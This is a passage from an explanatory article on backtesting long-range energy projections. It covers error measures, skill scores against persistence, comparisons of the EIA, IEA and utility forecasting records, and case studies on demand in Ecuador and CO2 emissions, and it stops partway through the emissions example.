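Coal had by far the largest percentage error, but gas had the largest log error. EIA projected half of what gas plants generated, while its coal projection was 1.8 times the actual figure. The rankings differ because percentage error can't exceed 100% in size when a projection is too low, but has no limit when it is too high. A projection of 50 against an actual value of 100 has an error of −50%, and a projection of 100 against an actual value of 50 has an error of +100%, although both are wrong by a factor of two. Their log errors are −0.69 and +0.69.

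Raising *e* to the size of a log error gives the error as a factor, so 0.59 becomes 1.8. Small log errors, such as those for nuclear, nearly equal the percentage errors and need no conversion. EIA uses log errors to calculate the spread of its price errors, following Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), who argue in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting* that price errors are lopsided.

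Log errors are undefined for zero or negative values, so they do not solve the problem with the net imports row. They also favour the geometric mean over the ordinary average. Tofallis proves that a regression fitted by least squares on the log of the ratio predicts the geometric mean. If demand in 2050 is equally likely to be 100 or 200, the geometric mean is 141 and the ordinary average is 150. Adding up such projections for fifty states will therefore, on average, give a total that is too low.

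Fuel suppliers and grid planners have to deal with errors in physical units. These errors can be added up, which makes it easier to see that the errors for coal and gas are connected. Total generation has to equal projected demand in every year, so, as EIA points out, an overestimate for one source tends to bring an underestimate for another. EIA's average error for total electricity sales was only 7.4%. In 2018, coal generation was 922 billion kilowatt-hours below the projection and gas generation was 734 billion above it, largely because gas plants had replaced coal plants. Ranking coal and gas as separate failures therefore counts much of the same error twice.

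The average signed error keeps the minus signs, so it shows the direction of the error, which a MAPE discards. For coal generation it is +48.7%, almost the same as the MAPE of 48.8%, so practically all the error was in one direction. Large errors can cancel in a signed average, so it needs to be read together with an absolute measure. *Error measures* gives the example of outcomes that alternate between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has an average signed error of zero but is always wrong by 1, while a forecast that is always 0.5 too low is biased but has half the absolute error.

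EIA's *AEO2026 Release Presentation* (2026) plots Reference case projections of total energy consumption since 2005 against historical data, which makes bias easy to see. Kaack and colleagues tried subtracting past bias from the projections in the 2003 to 2014 outlooks. This made the projections worse for most quantities, except coal production and residential energy consumption.

### Regrouping errors by horizon

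EIA's detailed tables average the errors of all the outlooks that cover a given calendar year. For total energy consumption, the average error was 19.0% in 2020 and 10.7% in 2021. Some of this improvement is real, since consumption fell in the pandemic year and then partly recovered. But the outlooks of 1998 to 2002, which had some of the largest errors, stopped at 2020 and so are not in the 2021 average. For the outlooks that cover both years, the average fell from 15.4% to 11.2%, about half the apparent improvement.

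In their guide to forecast evaluation, Hewamalage and colleagues raise the standard question of whether to combine the steps of a forecast or score them separately. Separate scores are much more useful for anyone interested in 2050, and EIA's table has the data to calculate them. Each row begins in the year before the vintage's name, so the first entry is a one-year horizon and the fifth a five-year horizon. The 2000 outlook, for example, starts in 1999, so its ten-year error is the one for 2008.

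These are the signed percentage errors for total energy consumption in some of the vintages, with the average absolute error for all vintages in the last row:

| Vintage | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | −0.5 | −2.5 | −0.9 | +9.8 | +8.9 |
| 1998 | +0.1 | +5.3 | +7.7 | +16.2 | +18.8 |
| 2000 | −0.3 | +4.6 | +10.0 | +17.2 | +17.4 |
| 2002 | +2.2 | +7.3 | +18.1 | +26.4 | +40.4 |
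| 2004 | +0.1 | +5.4 | +21.4 | +25.4 | – |
| 2008 | +0.1 | +7.4 | +10.4 | +14.5 | – |
| 2012 | +1.0 | −0.5 | +6.5 | – | – |
| Mean absolute error, all vintages (number) | 0.6 (29) | 4.4 (25) | 9.2 (20) | 17.1 (15) | 22.3 (8) |

The headline figure of 9.2% is the average error at ten years. At twenty years the average error is 22.3%, and all eight projections were too high. The same eight vintages had an average error of 10.4% at ten years, close to the headline figure, so the larger error at twenty years is not because they were unusually poor.

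The largest error in the table, 40.4%, is for the 2002 outlook's projection of 2020, when the pandemic cut US consumption to 93.0 quadrillion British thermal units from 100.3 the year before. If consumption had stayed at its 2019 level, the error would have been about 30%. Scoring each horizon separately leaves only a handful of vintages per score, which makes the scores sensitive to events like this.

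The table also has no 25-year score. Its longest horizon is 24 years, available only for the 1998 outlook, which had an error of +27.2%, again for 2020. EIA also publishes the spread of its errors at each horizon, but only up to 16 years.

### Skill against simple benchmarks

Whether an error of 9% is good depends on how hard the quantity was to project. US nuclear generation stayed between 769 and 809 billion kilowatt-hours in every year from 2006 to 2021, so almost anyone could have projected it closely. A skill score takes this into account by comparing the forecaster's error with that of a simple benchmark:

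$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{forecaster}}}{E_{\text{benchmark}}}$$

Each $E$ is an average absolute error, or a MAPE, over the same years and horizons. A perfect forecaster scores 1, one who matches the benchmark scores 0, and one who does worse scores below 0.

Comparing forecasts with the usual benchmark, the persistence forecast, can reverse the ranking of energy sources. In the example from the 2010 outlook, persistence would have put nuclear generation in 2018 at 806 billion kilowatt-hours, 1 billion from the actual figure, while EIA missed by 54 billion. EIA's skill was −0.10 on coal and −0.25 on gas. EIA therefore did worst relative to the benchmark on nuclear, the source with the lowest MAPE in its table.

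EIA's total energy projections can be scored in the same way, using the actual values in its table. The vintages from 1995 to 2013 give 19 comparisons at a ten-year horizon. EIA's average error was 9.7% and persistence's was about 4%, for a skill of about −1.3. EIA was closer than persistence in 6 of the 19 cases. At twenty years, EIA's average error was 22.3% and persistence's was 5.0%. Persistence has a small advantage because it starts from later revisions of the data, but the revisions would have to be very large to change the result.

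These averages combine two periods with very different results. For the outlooks of 1995 to 1999, whose ten-year projections were for 2003 to 2007, the average error was 3.7% for EIA and 8.6% for persistence, giving EIA a skill of 0.57. For the outlooks of 2000 to 2013, the errors were 11.8% for EIA and 2.6% for persistence, giving a skill of −3.6. US energy use grew by about 15% between 1993 and 2005 and has been roughly flat since, but EIA's model projected growth throughout.

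Kaack and colleagues found that persistence beat EIA for 10 of 18 quantities, and they also attribute this to the decade they tested, which happened to suit persistence. This is a fair defence of EIA, since a benchmark that assumes no growth would do badly from 2026 if energy use started to rise again. But EIA's defenders would still have to explain why anyone should use a large model of the energy system instead of a flat line when the model could not predict whether the period would suit persistence.

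Another simple benchmark extends the recent trend. Total energy consumption rose from 87.4 quadrillion British thermal units in 1993 to 95.0 in 1998, and at that growth rate it would have reached 132.6 in 2018. The 2000 outlook projected 118.7, and the actual figure was 101.1. The trend missed by 31%, EIA by 17% and persistence by 6%, so EIA's skill score is 0.44 against the trend and −1.9 against persistence.

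A linear trend's accuracy depends on how many years of data the modeller fits it to. In Kaack and colleagues' test, a linear trend significantly outperformed EIA for eight of the quantities, but only when they chose the length of the fitted period to suit the test years. A forecaster at the time could not have done that, so this result is an upper limit on how well a linear trend could have performed. Persistence has no fitted period to choose, which is a good reason to report it first.

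Skill scores depend on the ratio of a projection's error to the error of persistence, which Armstrong and Collopy call the relative absolute error when it is calculated for a single projection. In their example, a method forecasts 120, persistence gives 105 and the actual value is 115, so the ratio is 5/10, or 0.5. The ratio becomes very large when persistence is almost exactly right. It was 54 for nuclear generation in 2018, and about 25 for the 2003 outlook's ten-year projection of total energy, where persistence missed by less than 1%.

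Armstrong and Collopy handle this by replacing ratios above 10 with 10 and those below 0.01 with 0.01. They recommend the median ratio for choosing between methods when only a few series are available. For EIA's 19 ten-year projections of total energy, the median ratio is 2.5, so EIA's error was typically two and a half times that of persistence.

Hyndman and Koehler prefer to divide a forecast's error by the average error of one-year persistence forecasts over the years before the cutoff, which is rarely close to zero. Between 1993 and 1998, total energy use changed by an average of 1.5 quadrillion British thermal units a year. The 2000 outlook's error for 2018 was 17.6 quadrillion, so its scaled error is about 11.6. Even persistence scores 4.0, because the divisor is a one-year error and the projection was for twenty years. Scaled errors are useful for comparing sources of very different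 sizes, or for series that pass through zero, but a scaled error of 1 is far too strict a standard for a long-range projection.

Armstrong and Collopy also tested the reliability of the error measures. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series, divided each set into five groups, and ranked the same forecasting methods by accuracy in every group. A reliable measure should produce similar rankings across groups. The average correlation between rankings was 0.20 for the root mean square error, 0.50 for MAPE and 0.70 for the share of series on which a method beat persistence. That share ignores the size of the errors, so a method can score well by narrowly beating persistence on most series while making very large errors on a few. The longest horizon they tested was six years, so these correlations may not hold at 25.

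They also warn that relative measures have little to do with the cost of being wrong. Cutting an error from 40 to 20 improves the ratio as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, but probably saves far more money. An investor sizing a gas pipeline would want the signed error in cubic feet a day at the horizon of the investment, and could use the skill score to judge whether the model predicted production better than the latest production figure did.

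## Comparing the accuracy of different forecasting organisations

Published error figures seldom show which organisation's projections have been most accurate, because each covers a different mix of fuels, regions, years and horizons. For example, EIA's average error for the price of imported crude oil is 45.6%, while *Oil projections in retrospect* (Wachtmeister, Henke and Höök, 2018) reports an average error of 37% for the IEA's oil price projections. But EIA's figure averages horizons from one year to more than twenty, and the IEA's covers only projections five years ahead, so the IEA's lower error may be due entirely to the shorter horizon.

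### How a pooled average can reverse a ranking

Suppose forecaster A errs by 2% at five years and 8% at fifteen, and forecaster B by 3% and 10%. A reviewer scores every projection that has an outcome so far, which gives one five-year and three fifteen-year projections from A, but three five-year and one fifteen-year from B. The average error is 6.5% for A and 4.75% for B, so B appears more accurate even though A is better at both horizons.

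| Forecaster | Error at 5 years | Error at 15 years | Projections scored | Pooled average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 8% | 1 short, 3 long | 6.5% |
| B | 3% | 10% | 3 short, 1 long | 4.75% |

B now looks clearly better, but only because most of its projections were short-horizon. Weighting the two horizons equally gives average errors of 5% for A and 6.5% for B, so A is again more accurate.

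This imbalance arises easily. An organisation that has published since the 1990s has many long projections with known outcomes, while one that started in 2015 has none longer than about ten years. The newer organisation can have the lower average error even if it is worse at every horizon. The cleanest comparison scores only the pairs of cutoff and target year that both organisations covered. If that leaves too few, the reviewer can average the errors separately at each horizon and then apply the same weights to both forecasters. The weights should reflect the horizons that matter to the user, so for an investor with a 15-year horizon, only the 8% and 10% errors count.

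The target years also have to match, since a forecaster with more projections for the pandemic year of 2020 would look less accurate. Outlooks published in the same year can also have different information cutoffs. RFF notes that two of the 1.5°C scenarios published in 2025, from Equinor and the research firm BNEF, repeat scenarios from earlier years. It also finds that the latest reference scenario from Japan's Institute of Energy Economics (IEEJ) does not seem to include recent US cuts in support for renewables, which other 2025 outlooks included.

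Even a perfectly matched comparison can give an unstable ranking if it covers few years. The Baker Institute's *What's Happening to Oil Market Forecasts?* compares short-term forecasts of growth in world oil demand. For 2023, OPEC forecast growth of 2.2 million barrels a day, the IEA 1.9 million and the EIA 1.1 million, and OPEC came closest. For 2022, OPEC had forecast 4.2 million and had the largest error. A forecaster that tends to aim high will look more accurate when demand is strong, so a ranking from one or two years mostly reflects how strong demand was in those years.

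### Putting outlooks on the same basis

Before RFF can compare outlooks each year, it has to standardise them, starting by converting everything to quadrillion British thermal units (Btu) a year. This conversion can introduce errors larger than the differences between forecasters. RFF counts 1.832 quadrillion Btu for each million barrels a day of liquid fuels, but 1.976 for each million barrels a day of *oil equivalent*, which some outlooks use. A demand figure of 100 million barrels a day therefore becomes 183 quadrillion Btu in the first unit and 198 in the second. Confusing the two adds an error of 8%, twice the IEA's average error for world oil supply five years ahead.

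RFF's notes mistakenly give the conversion for natural gas as 30.464 quadrillion Btu per billion cubic metres, when 30.464 is the number of billion cubic metres per quadrillion Btu. By that conversion, the 75 billion cubic metres of gas India used in 2024 would contain about 2,285 quadrillion Btu, more than 13 times the energy in all the coal the world burned that year. Comparing a converted figure with a familiar total is a quick way to catch such mistakes.

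The organisations also assume different energy contents for the same physical quantity of fuel, by up to 10%. Some include wood and dung that households gather for themselves, and others leave it out. RFF lists several more differences in what the published figures cover:

| Quantity | Difference in coverage |
|---|---|
| Regional oil demand | The IEA and IEEJ report fuel for international shipping and aviation separately; the others add it to the region where the trip starts |
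| Liquid fuels | BNEF's figures cover oil only, without biofuels |
| Electricity generation | The IEA includes power that grid operators turn away; Equinor leaves out power used to make hydrogen |
| Natural gas | ExxonMobil includes gas that producers burn off at the well |
| Wind and solar | OPEC combines them with geothermal energy |

Primary energy, meaning energy before conversion into electricity or fuel, is the hardest quantity to compare across forecasters. Wind turbines and solar panels burn no fuel, so there is no obvious figure for the primary energy in their electricity. Suppose a country uses 100 units of fossil fuel and 20 units of wind and solar electricity. One method counts the electricity as it is, for a total of 120. Another counts the fuel that a power plant with 40% efficiency would have needed to generate it, which is 50 units, for a total of 150. Two forecasters who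 expect the same future but use different methods would therefore appear to disagree by 25%.

Comparing growth rates does not solve this problem. If wind and solar output doubles and fossil use stays the same, the first total grows by 17% and the second by 33%. The reviewer has to recalculate both projections with the same method, or score fuels and electricity separately.

Comparing growth rates helps when differences in coverage stay fairly constant. Suppose organisation X puts today's demand at 100 and projects 110 in ten years, while organisation Y, which counts a few more fuels, starts from 104 and projects 112. Demand then grows by 8%. Measured against X's data, where the outcome is 108, X's projection was 1.9% too high and Y's was 3.7% too high. But by Y's own definitions the outcome is 112.3, so Y's projection was only 0.3% too low. Dividing each projection by the organisation's own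 starting figure correctly shows that Y was closer.

Harmonising can also put one organisation's assumptions into another's projection. For example, RFF's *Global Energy Outlook 2025* estimates solar capacity for organisations that publish only solar generation, using the average output per unit of capacity implied by an IEA scenario. This is fine for a chart of trends, but in a backtest part of the capacity error would come from the IEA's assumption, so it is safer to score only the figures each organisation published.

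### Which scenario counts as the forecast

The choice of scenario can matter more than any of these adjustments. Agencies also object to being scored. The IEA does not call any of its scenarios a forecast, and it explains in *Understanding GEC Model scenarios* that readers should compare them to see what drives the different outcomes.

Critics reply that people use the IEA's scenarios as forecasts and that the agency knows it. *The Peak of the Oil Age*, a study of the IEA's oil projections, quotes the agency's 2008 outlook as offering a framework for assessing "likely future trends", and notes that the British government and the Swedish energy authority relied on them. *Why did the historical energy forecasting succeed or fail?* (Liao, Cai and colleagues, 2016) says the IEA dislikes being called a forecaster but makes predictions all the same. A critic in pv magazine USA's *Has the International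 Energy Agency finally improved at forecasting solar growth* (2020) complains that the disclaimer makes the projections impossible to fault, since "any error you find must be attributed to that".

There are reasonable arguments for and against scoring a scenario whose policy assumptions proved wrong, such as EIA's assumption that tax credits would expire. But governments often change policies, so if scenarios could be scored only when their policy assumptions held, none would ever be tested. Mohn (2016) argues that outside assumptions drive important parts of the IEA's scenarios, and that readers should treat these scenarios with as much caution as any other projection. It is therefore reasonable to score scenarios as forecasts when people use them that way.

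The reviewer has to pick which scenario to score before looking at the outcome. Suppose one organisation publishes two scenarios, 90 and 120, another publishes a single projection of 112, and the actual value is 118. Picking the nearest scenario afterwards gives the first organisation an error of 1.7% and the second 5.1%. But the scenario of 90 was 24% too low, and users could not have known at publication which scenario to trust. If reviewers always picked the nearest scenario, an organisation could look very accurate by publishing many.

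RFF's grouping into reference, evolving-policy and ambitious climate scenarios is a reasonable starting point for a backtest, but it sorts projections partly by their results. RFF places some scenarios by their assumptions and others by how closely their emissions path resembles the rest of the group. This makes charts easier to read, but a scenario with unusual results can end up being scored among scenarios with quite different assumptions.

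### What the return of the Current Policies Scenario changes

The IEA dropped its Current Policies Scenario with the 2020 outlook and brought it back in 2025, alongside the Stated Policies Scenario. According to RMI's *Five Takeaways from the Latest Global Energy Analysis*, some readers took the revived scenario for the most likely future, while experts quoted in Eco-Business' *More fossil fuels by 2050?* rejected it as out of step with energy markets. A reviewer in the 2030s will therefore have to choose which of the two scenarios to treat as the IEA's forecast.

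The IEA's Current Policies and Stated Policies Scenarios could score very differently. By 2050, coal demand in China falls by 36% in the first and by 60% in the second. If the Current Policies projection is right, the Stated Policies projection will be about 38% too low. If the Stated Policies projection is right, the Current Policies projection will be 60% too high. It would be sensible to score both scenarios at every horizon from now on, and to report both results whatever they are. The two scores would not be independent tests, because the IEA uses the same assumptions about population and economic growth in both scenarios. If growth is much slower than expected, both projections will probably be too high.

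The gap from 2020 to 2024 also breaks the IEA scenario's historical record, and the scenario's definition has changed. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes the 2017 and 2018 versions, in which policies ended on their expiry dates. In the 2025 version, the IEA continues policies past those dates but does not strengthen them. The older rule would tend to make wind and solar projections too low wherever governments renewed their subsidies, as happened with EIA's projections. The new rule removes that cause of error, so the record of the older versions is a poor guide to the accuracy of the new one.

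But the new version also assumes that weak grids, lack of finance and similar obstacles slow the spread of new technologies, which could push its projections in the same direction. The IEA says that the scenario tends to show slower adoption than in recent years. If solar power keeps growing at its recent pace, the projection will be too low even if no government adopts a new policy.

Comparisons across editions can confuse revisions to an organisation's outlook with changes of scenario. RFF reports that the IEA's projections of US coal-fired generation in 2035 ranged from 1,740 terawatt-hours to 29 terawatt-hours across its 2015, 2024 and 2025 outlooks. Technology, fuel prices and federal policy explain much of this sixty-fold range. But the 2015 figures come from the Current Policies Scenario, which the 2024 outlook did not include, so for that year RFF used Stated Policies and a more ambitious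 scenario based on government pledges. Measuring how far the IEA revised its outlook would require following a single scenario. The closest to a continuous series is the New Policies Scenario of the 2010s and its successor, Stated Policies.

### The IEA's record

Lopez and colleagues at LUT University in Finland published the widest review of the IEA's record in *Renewable and Sustainable Energy Reviews* in 2025. They compared the World Energy Outlooks from 1993 to 2022 with actual outcomes, separating "outlook" scenarios, which follow current policy developments, from normative ones. Three of the researchers summarised the results in pv magazine (*IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development*, 2025). They reported that projections of primary and final energy demand were largely accurate, while projections of renewable electricity, especially solar, were far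 too low. The summary gives no average errors, so its finding on demand is hard to compare with EIA's percentages.

In *Hits and Misses*, Pielke independently analyses the same data and also finds that the outlook scenarios tracked total energy demand well. But Pielke describes the actual path of demand as steady and almost linear, interrupted only by the financial crisis and the pandemic. A straight line drawn through earlier years would probably have done well too, so the scenarios' accuracy is weak evidence that the IEA's model adds much to a simple trend.

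The results for individual fuels were worse. The IEA's outlook scenarios of 2006 to 2008 projected a huge increase in coal-fired electricity. The IEA had cut this projection substantially by 2010 and made another large cut in its 2020 to 2022 editions. RFF argued in 2026 that recent projections of a steep fall in coal power may be too optimistic, because China and India are still building coal plants.

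For solar and nuclear power, Pielke looks at the normative scenarios. Actual solar installations far exceeded them, and nuclear generation has been below all of them since 2010. The nuclear shortfall does not show a bad forecast, since these scenarios only describe a route to a goal. But solar power outgrew even a scenario designed to show ambitious climate action, so the IEA must have misjudged how fast and how cheaply the technology could spread. In its 2012 scenario for keeping warming below 2°C, solar generation reached 2,200 terawatt-hours in 2035. Actual solar generation was already 2,100 terawatt-hours in 2024.

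Part of the LUT researchers' case against the IEA compares one projection with another, which is not a backtest. They point out in pv magazine that the IEA's 2022 net-zero scenario has 15.5 terawatts of solar capacity in 2050, against 63.4 terawatts in their own university's projection. Nobody will know for decades which is closer, and the LUT team favours an energy system that runs entirely on renewables. Their comparison of installation rates is more persuasive, because annual solar installations in the same IEA scenario peak at 657 gigawatts in 2040, and the world already installed 593 gigawatts in 2024.

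Projections of total demand can also be accurate while those for large regions are wrong. Liao and colleagues scored the reference projections for 2000 and 2010 in eight editions of the IEA's outlook from 1993 to 2004. They compared average growth rates instead of quantities because countries such as Mexico and Poland joined the IEA's rich-country group during that period. The errors for the world and for rich countries were always within 2%, but the projections for China were too low by up to 8%.

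These errors are in percentage points of growth per year, so they compound over time. In the 2004 edition, the projected growth of China's energy use to 2010 was 5.7 points a year too low, which leaves actual use more than a third above the projection after six years. An error of 2 points a year over 17 years would put the projected level off by about 40%. Liao and colleagues' 2% therefore can't be compared directly with EIA's 9.2% for total US energy, which is an error in the level rather than in annual growth.

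Liao and colleagues trace part of the error to economic growth. When the IEA overestimated a region's GDP growth by one point, its projection of energy demand growth was typically about 0.64 points too high. But errors in GDP, population and oil prices, together with forecast length, explained only about 20% of the variation in the errors. The rest must come from the model itself or from factors the regression left out. Their 315 observations also cover only two target years, and many of them reflect China's unexpected boom after 2000.

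Wachtmeister and colleagues examined the IEA's oil outlooks from 2000 to 2016. Five years ahead, the average error was 4.8% for producers outside OPEC, 8.9% for OPEC, and 37% for unconventional oil, such as US shale oil. The error for world supply was only 4%, because the IEA overestimated OPEC production and underestimated US production, and these errors partly cancelled. The 4% is a reasonable guide for an importing country that cares only about world supply, but it greatly understates the error that matters to a company investing in US shale.

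### Electric utilities' load forecasts

Many US electric utilities have to file long-range plans that include forecasts of the energy their customers will use and of peak demand, the highest load at any one time. Carvallo, Larsen and colleagues (2016), in *Load Forecasting in Electric Utility Integrated Resource Planning*, compared the plans of 12 utilities in the western United States, filed between 2003 and 2007, with actual demand up to 2014. All but one overestimated the growth in energy use, and 8 of the 11 that forecast peak demand overestimated its growth. Actual growth was slowest for the utilities that had forecast the fastest growth.

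To make the figures comparable, Carvallo and colleagues had to work out what each utility had counted. Ten of the 12 included the power lost in transmission and distribution, but the public data on actual demand cover only sales to customers. If a forecast of 107 units includes 7 units of losses and customers then buy 100, the forecast looks 7% too high even though it was correct. The researchers added losses to the actual figures where necessary. They also added certain wholesale sales, and subtracted the expected savings of energy efficiency programmes from forecasts that did not already account for them, so the scores include any error in the expected savings.

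Carvallo and colleagues could not fully match the horizons. All the comparisons end in 2014, so a plan from 2007 has a horizon of seven years and one from 2003 has eleven. The older plans cover several normal years before the 2008 recession, while the newest cover almost none. Carvallo and colleagues defend including the recession as a stress test, since long-range forecasts will always encounter such events. That is a good argument for judging the utilities as a group, but including the recession makes the ranking among them less reliable.

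The study also found that utilities with more complex models tended to have smaller errors, and those with more industrial customers tended to have larger ones. With only 12 utilities, it is hard to separate these effects from each other or from luck. The most accurate forecasts of peak demand came from utilities that had expected relatively little growth. Any forecaster who expected low growth would have done well in a period of unexpectedly slow growth, just as OPEC did well with its high forecast for 2023.

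The utilities lowered their forecasts in later plans, but kept expecting a quick recovery from the recession and overestimating demand. These overestimates seem to have had little effect on what they built or bought. The total power capacity they added was close to what they had planned, although demand grew much less than they had forecast. Carvallo and colleagues conclude that the accuracy of load forecasts may matter less for these decisions than people generally believe.

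## What a five-year test can say about 25 years ahead

Published holdout tests often cover only about five years, even when the projection runs to 2050. A small percentage error over five years is some evidence for such a projection, but much weaker evidence than it appears. A longer test would be better, but the historical record contains very few separate 25-year periods.

### Counting the 25-year tests

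In a rolling-origin test with at least 20 years of training data, an annual series from 1965 to 2025 allows 17 cutoffs for a 25-year horizon, from 1984 to 2000. The outcomes all fall between 1985 and 2025, a span of 41 years, which is too short for two separate 25-year windows. Even the first and last forecast windows overlap, from 2001 to 2009. Including the training years, two windows with no overlap would take 70 years of data, and five would take 145 years, which means a series starting in 1881.

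The effective number of trials is the number of independent tests that would carry as much information as a set of overlapping ones. To calculate it, assume that each year brings an unpredictable shock, unrelated to the shocks of other years, and that a forecast's error is the sum of the shocks since its cutoff. Two forecasts with horizon $H$ made $k$ years apart then share $H-k$ shocks, and the correlation between their errors is $1-k/H$, or zero if $k$ is larger than $H$. For $n$ forecasts with correlations $\rho_{ij}$, the effective number is

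$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n^2}{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\rho_{ij}}$$

This measures how precisely the tests reveal a method's bias, meaning its average signed error. For the series from 1965 to 2025 it gives:

| Horizon | Cutoffs | Separate windows in 41 years | Effective number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 37 | 8.2 | 7.7 |
| 10 years | 32 | 4.1 | 3.6 |
| 15 years | 27 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 20 years | 22 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
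| 25 years | 17 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The 17 forecasts at 25 years therefore provide about as much information about bias as 1.3 independent ones. Training on less data allows more cutoffs. With only six years of data before each cutoff, the same series allows 31 forecasts at 25 years, but their outcomes span only 55 years, or 2.2 windows of 25 years. Estimating growth from six years of data would also make the method less accurate.

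### How errors grow with the horizon

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derive how fast errors should grow for one simple method, which they went on to test on technology costs. The method takes the last known value and extends the average past growth rate from there. Let $y_t$ be the logarithm of the quantity in year $t$. Each year it changes by a constant drift $\mu$, which is the underlying growth rate, plus a random shock $n_t$ whose typical size (its standard deviation) is $s$:

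$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The forecaster does not know $\mu$ and estimates it as $\hat\mu$, the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. The forecast for $H$ years ahead is $y_t + \hat\mu H$, and the actual value will be $y_t + \mu H$ plus all the shocks that occur in between. Subtracting one from the other gives the error:

$$\text{error} = H(\mu - \hat\mu) + \sum_{i=t+1}^{t+H} n_i$$

The shocks in the sum are independent, so their variances add up to $s^2H$. The estimate $\hat\mu$ is an average of $m$ changes, so its variance is $s^2/m$, and multiplying the estimate by $H$ multiplies the variance by $H^2$. Past and future shocks are unrelated, so the two parts simply add:

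$$\text{variance of the error} = s^2\left(H + \frac{H^2}{m}\right)$$

The typical error is the square root of this. With yearly shocks of 2% and growth estimated from 20 yearly changes, it works out as follows:

| Horizon | Typical error from shocks | Typical error from misjudged growth | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.0% | 0.4% | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 4.5% | 2.2% | 5.0% |
| 10 years | 6.3% | 4.5% | 7.7% |
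| 15 years | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% |
| 20 years | 8.9% | 8.9% | 12.6% |
| 25 years | 10.0% | 11.2% | 15.0% |

The typical error triples between five years and 25, even without any structural change. Misjudged growth accounts for only a fifth of the error variance at five years, with random shocks making up the rest, but for more than half at 25 years. A five-year test therefore mostly measures the forecaster's luck with shocks, rather than the accuracy of the growth rate on which a 25-year projection mainly depends.

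The 25-year error could be larger for several reasons. Estimating growth from only five yearly changes raises the typical error at 25 years from 15% to 24%. Shocks may also be correlated from one year to the next, and Farmer and Lafond extend the formula to cover this. If each year's shock has a correlation of 0.4 with the previous year's, the typical error rises to about 6% at five years and 20% at 25. Estimating $s$ from the same short record also adds some uncertainty.

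But the formula could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that shocks last. If a recession lowers energy use by 2%, the formula treats that 2% as a permanent loss. A forecaster who fits a straight line to the logarithm of energy use assumes that use will return to the line. With a scatter of 2% around a line fitted to 20 years of data, the typical error is 2.3% at five years and only 3.4% at 25. The two assumptions lead to very different levels of confidence about 2050, and a few decades of annual data are often not enough to choose between them. Farmer and Lafond found most of their series much too short for the standard statistical tests, though assuming lasting shocks gave them better forecasts on average.

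### Growth rates that look alike for five years

Suppose energy demand is 100 today. After five years it will be 105.1 if it grows by 1% a year and 110.4 if it grows by 2%, a difference of about 5%. That is no larger than the typical five-year error in the table above. After 25 years demand will be 128 or 164, a difference of 28%.

Suppose a modeller projects 2% annual growth and demand actually grows by 1% a year, with no shocks. The errors in a five-year holdout test would be 1%, 2%, 3%, 4% and 5%, for a MAPE of 3%. Many researchers would call that highly accurate, but the same gap in growth rates produces a 28% error by year 25.

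With yearly shocks of 2%, a growth rate estimated from five years of data has a typical error of about 0.9 percentage points. It would take about 16 years of data for a one-point difference to be twice the typical error, even assuming the growth rate stayed constant throughout.

### Electricity demand in Ecuador

*Exploratory Analysis of the Interactions Between Territorial Development Patterns and Electricity Demand* (Peña, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) projects that demand will grow from 2,914 megawatts in 2024 to 6,940 in 2050, or 3.45% a year. The study covers Ecuador's coastal region, although parts of it describe the same figures as national demand. The team compared 11 methods, fitting them to data for 2000 to 2019 and holding out 2020 to 2024. The recommended method had a mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) of 6.08%.

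The recommended method fits a straight line to the logarithm of demand, with the calendar year as its only input. It uses none of the data the team assembled, which included economic indicators and census data on households, education and access to services. The 6.08% is therefore a score for the assumption that demand keeps growing at its average rate since 2000.

The yearly errors are more informative than the average:

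| Year | Actual demand (MW) | Forecast (MW) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,165.6 | 2,484.0 | +14.7% |
| 2021 | 2,401.0 | 2,569.6 | +7.0% |
| 2022 | 2,510.9 | 2,658.3 | +5.9% |
| 2023 | 2,761.4 | 2,749.9 | −0.4% |
| 2024 | 2,914.1 | 2,844.8 | −2.4% |

Peña and colleagues read the shrinking errors as a sign that the method tracks the long-run path of demand. But actual demand grew by 7.7% a year between 2020 and 2024, more than twice the forecast's 3.45%. The errors shrank because the forecast started much too high and grew much too slowly, so demand caught up with it in 2023. If both growth rates continued, the forecast would be about 20% too low by 2029. Demand probably won't keep growing at 7.7%, since some of that was recovery from the pandemic, but the test gives no evidence that 3.45% is the right rate.

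The crossing could also mean that demand had fallen below its long-run trend and then returned to it, which would support the method. In an earlier test on 2018 and 2019, the line was also too high, by about 12%. Peña and colleagues report a Durbin–Watson statistic of 0.17 for that test (it is near 2 when successive errors are unrelated), so departures from the line last for years. It's hard to tell from one departure and return in five years of data whether the same thing will happen again.

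As with the French heating model, the team used the holdout to choose the method, so it was no longer a clean test. They first dropped three methods that projected falling demand to 2050, which they considered implausible. From the rest they chose the straight line because it had the lowest error in 2020 to 2024, so 6.08% probably understates its error on new data. The straight line had been the worst of all 11 methods in the 2018 to 2019 test, and the best, a gradient boosting model, was among the three they dropped. The results of the two short tests differ so much that neither is much use for ranking the methods.

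Methods with similar holdout scores can also project very different demand in 2050. The runner-up, which fits a curve instead of a straight line, had a MAPE of 6.53%, less than half a percentage point worse than the recommended method. It projects 9,427 megawatts in 2050, which is 36% more. Planners who chose between the two by score would be using that small difference to decide whether the country needs an extra 2,500 megawatts. Peña and colleagues are more cautious than their headline score suggests, and advise planners to use a range of scenarios. Their 95% range for 2050 runs from 1,436 to 12,645 megawatts, or from half of today's demand to more than four times today's demand.

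### Carbon dioxide emissions to 2060

Oyinlola, Ajayi and colleagues (2026), in *Time Series–Based CO2 Emission Forecasting and Energy Mix Analysis for Net-Zero Transitions*, project the annual emissions of five countries from 2023 to 2060. They used 80% of their 2000 to 2023 data for training and 20% for testing, so the test period for a 37-year projection is about five years.

For Russia, the best method had a MAPE of 3.07%, which looks excellent, and an R² of −2.188, which looks terrible. R² compares a method's squared errors with those of a flat line drawn at the average of the test years. It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that only matches the flat line. An R² of −2.188 means the method's squared errors were about 3.2 times the flat line's. The method's root mean square error was 59 million tonnes, so the flat line's would have been about 33 million.

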